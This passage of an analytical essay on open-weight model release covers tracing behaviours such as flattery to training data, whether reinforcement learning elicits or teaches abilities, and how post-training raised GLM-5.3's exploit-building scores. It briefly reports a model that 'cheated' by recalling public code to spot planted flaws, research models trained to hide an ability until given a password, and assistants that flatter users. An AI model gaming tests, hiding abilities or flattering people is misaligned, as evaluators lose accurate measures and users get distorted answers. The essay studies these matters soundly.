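Data attribution tries to measure causes in the data without retraining the model. One common method is the influence function, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to machine learning. Call the flattering answer the query $q$, and let $z$ be one training example. The loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts it, so a lower loss on $q$ means that the model is more likely to give that answer. The method estimates how fast the loss on $q$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to $z$:

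$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(q)$ and $L(z)$ are the losses on the query and the training example. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is a list with one number for each of the model's weights. Each number is how fast the loss on $z$ rises as that weight increases. The gradient $\nabla L(q)$ is the same list for the query. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

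The formula comes from working out how the weights would shift if $z$ had slightly more importance in training. At the end of training, the average loss is at its lowest point, so the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. Extra importance $\epsilon$ for $z$ adds a pull of $-\epsilon \nabla L(z)$, and the weights shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$ before the pulls cancel again. Multiplying that shift by $\nabla L(q)$ gives the change in the loss on $q$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the formula. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$.

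For a model with only two weights, suppose that

$$\nabla L(q) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla L(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $\nabla L(z)$ by the inverse of this $H$ divides its first entry by 4 and its second by 0.5, giving 0.5 and −2. Multiplying these by the entries of $\nabla L(q)$ and adding gives −1.5, which the minus sign in the formula changes to 1.5. Extra weight on $z$ therefore raises the loss on the flattering answer, so training on $z$ makes flattery less likely. With 1,000 training examples, removing $z$ would lower the loss on $q$ by about 0.0015.

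Without $H$, the same calculation gives −1, which would suggest that $z$ encourages flattery. The two results differ because the training loss is nearly flat along the second weight. Changing that weight barely raises the total loss on the other examples, so $z$ moves it a long way.

The estimate is rough for large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys and nearly flat directions, and its developer may stop training before it reaches the bottom of any valley. In a nearly flat direction, the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the 0.5 in the example were 0.001, the influence would jump from 1.5 to 999.5. Researchers add a constant to the diagonal of $H$ to prevent this, but the estimate then depends partly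 on the constant they choose.

Size is another problem, since $H$ has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a layer-by-layer approximation to reach models with up to 52 billion weights. They checked its accuracy against a mathematical substitute for retraining, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They studied only pretrained models, so their results bear on how a model became able to give an answer, but can't explain why the finished assistant gives that answer rather than another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method across training stages, but tests the underlying approximation on a model with only about 1.6 million weights in the parts under study.

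Researchers can test an attribution method by building a case in which they know the right answer. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces another such method, fine-tunes a model on a set of abstracts, picks out facts that the model gets right only after the fine-tuning, and checks whether the method identifies abstracts that contain them. It is harder to check whether a method has correctly traced a habit such as flattery, which may come from a great many documents at once.

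Liu and colleagues considered influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty have since avoided part of the computation by sampling. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they took 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data, less than half of one per cent, and estimated how much each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. They then combined the estimates within each of 576 categories of text. The combined estimates show which kinds of writing influenced the answers, but can't single out one document among the billion. To test the result, they made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, though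 Ai2, which made the model, did not report how much further.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most convincing test, and the most expensive, is to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That covers one run of the finished recipe, so a researcher who wanted to test five suspect datasets separately would need five such runs.

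Biderman and colleagues reduced the compute needed by repeating only the last part of training. To test whether the frequency of masculine pronouns in the training text affects a model's gender bias, they took a Pythia checkpoint from 7% before the end of training and resumed with the same data in the same order, but with the masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, and for one of them they also started from 21% before the end. Two models with different training sets would have differed in many other ways, but here only the pronouns changed, so they must have caused any difference from the original beyond random variation. Measured bias fell.

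At Ai2's prices, repeating the last 7% of Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining would take a little over three days and cost about $160,000. A well-funded university group could afford that, but few groups could do it often. This shortcut can also miss the source of a behaviour, because the model may have learned it long before the point where the researcher resumes training.

### What each kind of access allows

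A tick in the table marks something that the method needs. Retraining needs the developer's training code as well.

| Method | API | Weights | Checkpoints | Data | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the prompt | ✓ | | | | Which inputs bring out the behaviour, but no source |
| Probe | | ✓ | | | Mechanism: the model holds the relevant information |
| Activation patching | | ✓ | | | Mechanism: an internal state causes the behaviour |
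| Steering | | ✓ | | | Mechanism: a direction controls the behaviour |
| Comparing checkpoints | | ✓ | ✓ | | Training stage |
| Searching the training text | ✓ | | | ✓ | Training data: leads to follow up |
| Influence functions | | ✓ | | ✓ | Training data: a rough estimate of the effect |
| Retraining the last part without the suspect data | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Training data: a cause |

The main objection to the case for tracing is that most open-weight releases support only the first half of this table. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, calls Ai2's models notable because, unlike most open-weight models, they come with their full training data and checkpoints. The signatories of Nvidia's letter promise that open weights will let outsiders examine a model. They are right about its mechanisms, but outsiders can learn much less from the weights about which training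 data led the model to flatter people.

The models that support everything in the table are also much smaller than the largest open-weight ones. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used a version of OLMo 2 from 2024 because it was the best model under 10 billion weights that the researchers knew of with enough checkpoints to follow its training. So outsiders can trace behaviour most fully in models that are unlikely to have the hidden abilities that critics of open release fear most.

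Supporters can answer that a small, fully open model may show how a behaviour arises in large ones. That works if the behaviour has the same source in both. Grosse and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They found that patterns of influence vary significantly with a model's size, and they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the larger assistant whose answers they were trying to explain.

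## Whether capabilities found after release were already in the weights

Critics of open release argue that a developer's tests understate the abilities of the model it releases. That is true of an ability only if the released weights already supported it. Suppose a model fails a chemistry exam, then passes after somebody downloads it and fine-tunes it on worked problems. The same rise in score could come from the fine-tuning teaching the model chemistry or from it getting the model to use chemistry it had learned in pretraining.

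The overhang formula given earlier counts both cases, since it measures only the score somebody could reach on a given budget. But if the fine-tuning created the ability, "overhang" is a misleading word for the gain, because the released model had no hidden ability for testers to miss. The difference also affects who can obtain the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, because doing so can take very little data and computing. Teaching a model something new takes more of both, and the amount needed is more predictable.

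In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on models they had trained to hide an ability until the user gives a password. They therefore knew the ability was there, whereas researchers have to infer this with an ordinary model.

### Counting rare successes

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on its fiftieth. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. The formula is the one for independent searchers, with $p$ now the chance that a single answer is right:

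$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@32 is about 48% and its pass@256 is about 99.4%. If it solves the problem in 0% of samples, pass@$k$ is 0 for every $k$. Sampling 256 answers per problem separates these two cases almost completely, whereas sampling one answer hardly distinguishes them.

Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, researchers draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

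$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$, and the top is the number of those ways that include no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are right and $k$ is 5, there are 252 choices and 56 of them miss both correct answers, so the estimate is 78%. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula would give 67%, and that formula's estimates are too low on average.

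A model that gets none of 256 answers right in such a test may still have the ability, since its true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would spell out the right reasoning if $k$, the number of answers sampled, were astronomically large. So whether an ability counts as present depends on how large a $k$ one allows, just as overhang depends on a budget.

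A user also has to recognise the right answer. At a 2% success rate, 256 samples contain about five right answers and 251 wrong ones. A programmer can run each against a set of tests, but a patient who wants a diagnosis has no such check.

Developers have started to use the measure on their own base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, uses it because base models often format answers incorrectly and their results vary a lot from sample to sample. The developers also found that the worked examples in the prompt had a large effect on scores. Longer examples generally raised the scores of the base models they tested on a set of competition mathematics problems, with no change to the weights.

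### What reinforcement learning changes

The central dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming. In this method, a program scores the model's output by checking the final answer or running the code. Many researchers believed that this training taught models new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues tested that belief by comparing models before and after the training at large values of $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

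For mathematics, they used base models from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and versions of them that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples. With one answer per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of answers per problem, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

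Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might solve eight of ten problems in 10% of samples each and never solve the other two. Its average pass@1 would be 8% and its pass@256 almost exactly 80%. If training then raised the success rate to 90% on six of the problems and dropped it to zero on the rest, pass@1 would rise to 54% and pass@256 would fall to 60%. In one of their own training runs, Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

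Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. One of the benchmarks comes from AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case, it had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to account for the result. The same pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

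They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these looked like answers the base model tends to give. That check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. The programming and image experiments have a different weakness as evidence about base models, because their starting models had already had some post-training.

The results suggest that most of the gain from this kind of training is elicitation. After training, models succeeded most of the time at tasks where they had succeeded once in fifty attempts. This fits the Olmo 3 report's finding that spurious rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones, since a model can hardly learn mathematics from a meaningless reward. However, Yue and colleagues studied small models and fairly modest training runs, and they left open whether much more training would eventually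 give a model capabilities that its base model lacks.

### Better answers from unchanged weights

If a better sampling method raises a model's score without changing its weights, further training can't have created the ability. Karan and Du (2025) tried to match reinforcement learning this way in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

Their idea was to favour answers that the model already considers likely. If the model gives a whole answer $x$ the probability $p(x)$, they draw answers in proportion to

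$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ greater than 1. When $\alpha$ is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Many services already offer a similar setting, called temperature. A low temperature makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly, one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution, with probability 40%, and opening B leads to three different solutions, with probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low temperature squares the total probabilities of the two openings, 0.4 and 0.6, so A's share falls from 40% under ordinary sampling to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the full solutions instead gives 0.16 for A and three times 0.04 for B, so A's share rises to 57%. This second method, which Karan and Du call power sampling, favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads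 to several less likely ones.

Computing the probability of every possible answer is infeasible, so the method approximates. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version using a rule based on the probability the model assigns to each. It repeats this ten times per block and never checks whether an answer is right. On average, the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

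Karan and Du compared the method with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems, which the reinforcement learning did not cover.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
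|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On mathematics, power sampling brought both Qwen models within four points of the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained by the first model and 13 of the 21 gained by the second. Anyone can therefore get a fair amount of what looks like new ability after reinforcement learning by changing only the original model's temperature setting.

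Power sampling beat reinforcement learning by 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, the most dramatic result in the table. This result is less informative because reinforcement learning had pushed the model below its starting score. Microsoft had also already post-trained Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as an assistant, so its results are weak evidence of what a base model contains.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* approaches the question by fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred weights stored at 16 bits take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. It is hard to see how a new skill could fit in that space, so the fine-tuning must mostly have redirected abilities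 that the other weights already supported.

### Training that does add something

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains one model on answers written by another, usually stronger one, did take a model beyond the abilities of its base. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The distilled version's pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ tested, including large $k$, where models trained only by reinforcement learning had scored lower than the base model.

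The difference probably comes from the source of the correct answers. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model learns from its own attempts, and Yue and colleagues drew eight per problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, giving training a correct answer to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08%. A stronger teacher can supply correct solutions that the student would almost never have produced.

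Reinforcement learning might still get past this limit in stages. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never find a success. If the model first practises problems that need only one of the steps, and reaches 80% on each, it will solve the two-step problem 64% of the time. Training that moves from easier problems to harder ones is usually called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title, which also describes the gain as "beyond the base model".

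Whether the base model in this example already had the ability is partly a matter of definition. Its pass@256 on the two-step problem is 2.5%, which most testers would read as a failure, but its pass@10,000 is 63%. One could say that the training taught the model to combine two skills, or that it made a very rare combination common. For someone assessing a release, this distinction matters less than the fact that 256 samples would probably have missed the ability.

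Yue and colleagues found that several current reinforcement learning methods mostly didn't add ability to a range of small models, but this can't show that reinforcement learning never does. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over many turns might do more. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks with tools, where a base model may not get far enough for anyone to measure its pass@k.

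### Measuring teaching and eliciting in bits

Donoway and colleagues, three of the four from Anthropic, have proposed measuring how much information a model takes from its training examples to improve its score. This measure doesn't require choosing a $k$. If the model already had the ability, the examples only have to indicate which ability to use.

The argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one half, someone with the same model as you needs one bit to tell you the answer. They need two bits if the probability is one quarter, and none if the model is certain of the right answer. In general, the number of bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability.

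Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends him the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical, and she sends the next. The messages get shorter as the model learns. At the end Bob has the fully trained model without Alice having sent him any weights.

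Some of what she sent will be of no use for later questions. To find the part that is, Donoway and colleagues subtract what it would cost to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. They call the remainder excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $y_i$ its answer, and $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights after training on the earlier examples. The term $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode that answer. The final weights are $\theta^*$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits per answer on new questions with those weights.

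A model answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions might start by guessing, so that encoding each answer takes one bit. If the first example makes the task clear and every later answer takes 0.1 bits, the total is 100.9 bits. Encoding 1,000 new answers with the finished model would take 100 bits, so the excess is 0.9 bits. Another model also goes from 1 bit to 0.1, but improves steadily over the whole set, at an average of 0.55 bits per answer. Its total is 550 bits and its excess is 450. Both models end with the same score, but the first only needed one example to show it the task, while the second had to learn from the whole set.

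One of the paper's toy models checks that the measure doesn't count mere training effort. The answers are coin flips, unrelated to the questions, so each of the 1,000 answers takes one bit to send. The finished model still needs one bit for each new answer because there was nothing to learn, so the excess is $1{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 0$. Further training until the model has memorised all 1,000 answers doesn't raise the excess, because the sum counts each example only the first time it appears in training.

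Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion weights. As the dataset grew, the excess per token fell steadily if the model already had the ability, but rose at first if it didn't, as examples that were no use alone became useful in combination. The researchers also took a task that required teaching and trained the model beforehand on the underlying skill, for example multiplication written in a different notation. The task then looked like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers had given the model the ability themselves.

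*Bits That Count* uses the same measure on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more bits.

The measure depends on the training method, though. A more efficient method needs fewer examples to teach the same thing, so the measured result would look more like elicitation. Learning the format of an answer can also distort the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens. More important for this dispute, they have worked out the theory only for supervised fine-tuning, where the examples include the right answers. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it can't settle whether Yue and colleagues are right. It could help determine how much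 of the ability of a model like Alpaca, the cheap fine-tune of LLaMA, came from LLaMA and how much from OpenAI's demonstrations.

Researchers also need examples of an ability before they can measure it, so the method can show that a suspected ability is latent, but it won't find one that nobody has thought of.

### Earlier experiments on abilities that prompts miss

Two papers from 2024 looked at when a model gains an ability during training and when that ability becomes visible. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether they could produce small blue ones, which they had never seen.

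With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, making "blue" bluer than in the training data. In the other, they added a "blue" component directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Both methods began working at about 6,000 steps in every run.

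For about 2,000 training steps, and in some runs for good, the model could draw small blue circles but didn't when prompted in the ordinary way. The researchers found something similar with photographs of celebrities. Ordinary prompts never produced a woman in a hat within 2 million steps, but changing the model's internal numbers did from about step 500,000. These are simple image models, and language models may behave differently. But the experiment shows the order of events unusually clearly, because the researchers could test every stage of training and knew exactly what was in the training data.

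Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a similar method to make forecasts. They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA with published checkpoints. When prompted, its weaker checkpoints scored no better than chance on some tests, while stronger ones scored above chance. Fine-tuning on a task raised weaker checkpoints above chance, and more fine-tuning data made this possible with even weaker checkpoints.

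They modelled the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold $E$, and rising in a straight line after that. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = a \, (\log D)^{b} + C$$

They fitted $a$, $b$ and $C$ to the results of fine-tuning weak checkpoints. Then they set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning. The predictions were close to the true threshold on all four tests. In the two best cases, they were based on models trained with about a quarter of the compute that success required. In the other two, the models had used about half.

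Snell and colleagues say that fine-tuning may surface an ability the weak checkpoints already have, or it may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. They therefore don't treat this as proof that the ability was there all along. The measure in bits was designed later to address this question.

### When "latent" is the right word

The term "overhang" fits best when nobody has changed the weights. The prompt "Let's think step by step" and Karan and Du's sampling method both brought out abilities that the released models already had. A harness is a less clear case because its tools add abilities of their own. If a model multiplies large numbers with a calculator, the weights supply only the ability to use the calculator.

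The description "already in the weights" also fits a capability that appears after a very small change, such as one involving a single example or a hundred weights. The extension of LLaMA's context window is close to this case, since it needed only a short fine-tuning run.

Whether reinforcement learning drew out an ability the model already had must be checked case by case. If the starting model already solves a problem within a practical number of samples $k$, the training mostly made a rare success reliable. If the starting model fails in thousands of samples and the trained model succeeds most of the time, calling the ability "latent" is a guess. After distillation from a stronger model, "latent" is usually wrong, at least for the part of the gain that came from the teacher. The release still matters in that case, because adding an ability to a capable model is far cheaper than building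 a capable model from scratch.

Before publishing a model, a developer can roughly forecast what reinforcement learning could make reliable, without doing the training, by drawing several hundred answers to each problem that can be checked automatically. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the pass@1 of every version they trained, so this test would have pointed to abilities that six current training methods had not yet made reliable. It would still miss abilities that users later teach the model or reach by training it in stages.

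## How far released models have been pushed beyond their first measured ability

Two 2026 models from the Chinese company Z.ai show how much post-training can add to the same base model. The company released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that both models use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the new weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

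### The same base model, two months apart

The table gives Z.ai's own scores, as percentages. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose. Odds account for the fact that seven points are harder to gain at 77% than at 50%.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.4 times |
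| CyberGym (finding known security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 1.6 times |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 times |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 times |
| AutomationBench (automation tasks) | 26.2 | 48.2 | 2.6 times |
| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 3.7 times |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task (building attacks) | 4.5 | 15.0 | 3.7 times |

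ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its odds are only a rough guide. Even so, results on the two tests of building attacks improved most. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

Z.ai calls this capability emergent, but Axios reports that the company trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai may have been surprised by how quickly the model improved, but it intended some improvement. The larger gains in building attacks could have come from that training or from the model's general improvement in programming, and the scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

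ExploitGym also allows a comparison between post-training and giving the model more time. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 39 with a six-hour limit, so tripling the time added 10. GLM-5.3 solved 105 with a two-hour limit, 76 more than GLM-5.2.

Outside testers measured a starting score close to the developer's, which matters because a developer that wants its new model to look good has a reason to report low scores for the old one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A later assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 24. The low score doesn't seem to have come from refusals, since GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked.

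The ExploitGym comparison is less reliable. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside the Claude Code harness and described the set-up for two rival models, but it did not describe the set-up for GLM-5.2. If it ran the older model differently, some of the gain on that test comes from the harness.

### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and concluded that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, a closed model, only to selected defenders because of that ability. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

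These rates, 12.2% and 13.7%, are too close to rank the two models. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the benchmark has only 41 vulnerabilities, and repeated attempts at the same one tend to succeed or fail together.

The result also makes Z.ai's own score more believable. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 on the partial-credit version of ExploitBench, and Z.ai reported 54.4 for GLM-5.3. The two testers ran the benchmark differently, but these scores also put GLM-5.3 close behind Mythos Preview.

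Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks chosen at random from its internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of them and GLM-5.2 on none. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because if each success were equally likely to come from either one, all four would come from GLM-5.3 one time in sixteen.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results are useful here. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, US government testers called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

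The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code reconstructed from memory. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already found.

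A model that remembers the original code can notice a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. Memory wouldn't help it with a company's private software, so scores for finding flaws in public code may overstate its ability elsewhere. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. The problem probably affects ExploitBench less, because that test gives the model the flaw to build on.

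### What this says about publishing weights

GLM-5.2's base model could support much more than GLM-5.2 showed in June, which is good evidence of overhang. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 itself, so the case doesn't show what outsiders can do with published weights. Nor does it show that publication sped up the discovery, since Z.ai would presumably have trained GLM-5.3 even if it had kept GLM-5.2 closed.

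Few outsiders could have repeated the training. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes even at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes six of them just to hold the model. Reinforcement learning takes several times as much memory, and the model must also make a very large number of attempts at the practice tasks.

Usage of the published model is consistent with this. Its Hugging Face page listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 quantised versions (compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware) and three fine-tuned ones. Some groups keep their fine-tuned models private, so the count is incomplete, but nearly all the shared versions had been compressed rather than trained further.

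Z.ai may have begun GLM-5.3's post-training from the base model it shares with GLM-5.2, rather than from the published GLM-5.2 weights, which were already post-trained. Z.ai did not link to a base checkpoint from GLM-5.3's card. An outsider working from GLM-5.2 would have had to train on top of the earlier post-training, which might have helped or got in the way.

A large company or a government could probably still have achieved much of the gain. Based on Z.ai's figures, the overhang on ExploitBench is 30 points for someone with the company's budget, data and skills. The figures don't include an estimate for a group with $10,000. Sampling GLM-5.2 several hundred times per task would help show how much of the gain came from elicitation and how much from new learning.

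Post-training also made up for a large difference in size. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many weights as GLM-5.3, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench when UK AISI / CAISI tested it in July. GLM-5.3, which had better post-training, scored 54.4 a few weeks later, although Z.ai measured that score itself. Choosing which releases to test most closely by their number of weights would have prioritised Kimi K3, the lower-scoring model.

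### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can look for such gains before releasing a model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025). The researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

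For biology, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles whose answer is a hidden string of text. They then compared the modified model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year.

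The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability in both areas, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The researchers thought gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capability already available to the public through other open-weight models, but would not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

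This is a much better test of an open model than running it as shipped, because the testers changed the weights. But it covered only two kinds of harm, used the methods and data OpenAI had in summer 2025, and gives only a lower bound on what the model could do.

Scoring below o3, the best closed model of the day, is reassuring only if o3 itself was below the dangerous level. Deciding that requires a separate judgement about what an attacker could do with o3.

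Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a similar study before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. In the internal evaluations, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. The company concluded from the combined evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

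That conclusion depends on which models others have already published. It makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equally capable one. But if ten developers each release a model three points better than the last on some dangerous task, and each decides that three points is immaterial, they raise the public level by 30 points without anyone deciding that 30 points was acceptable. A single strong release can also raise the level that much at once. After GLM-5.3, a new model can be far better at building attacks than GLM-5.2 was and still add little to the capability already available for download.

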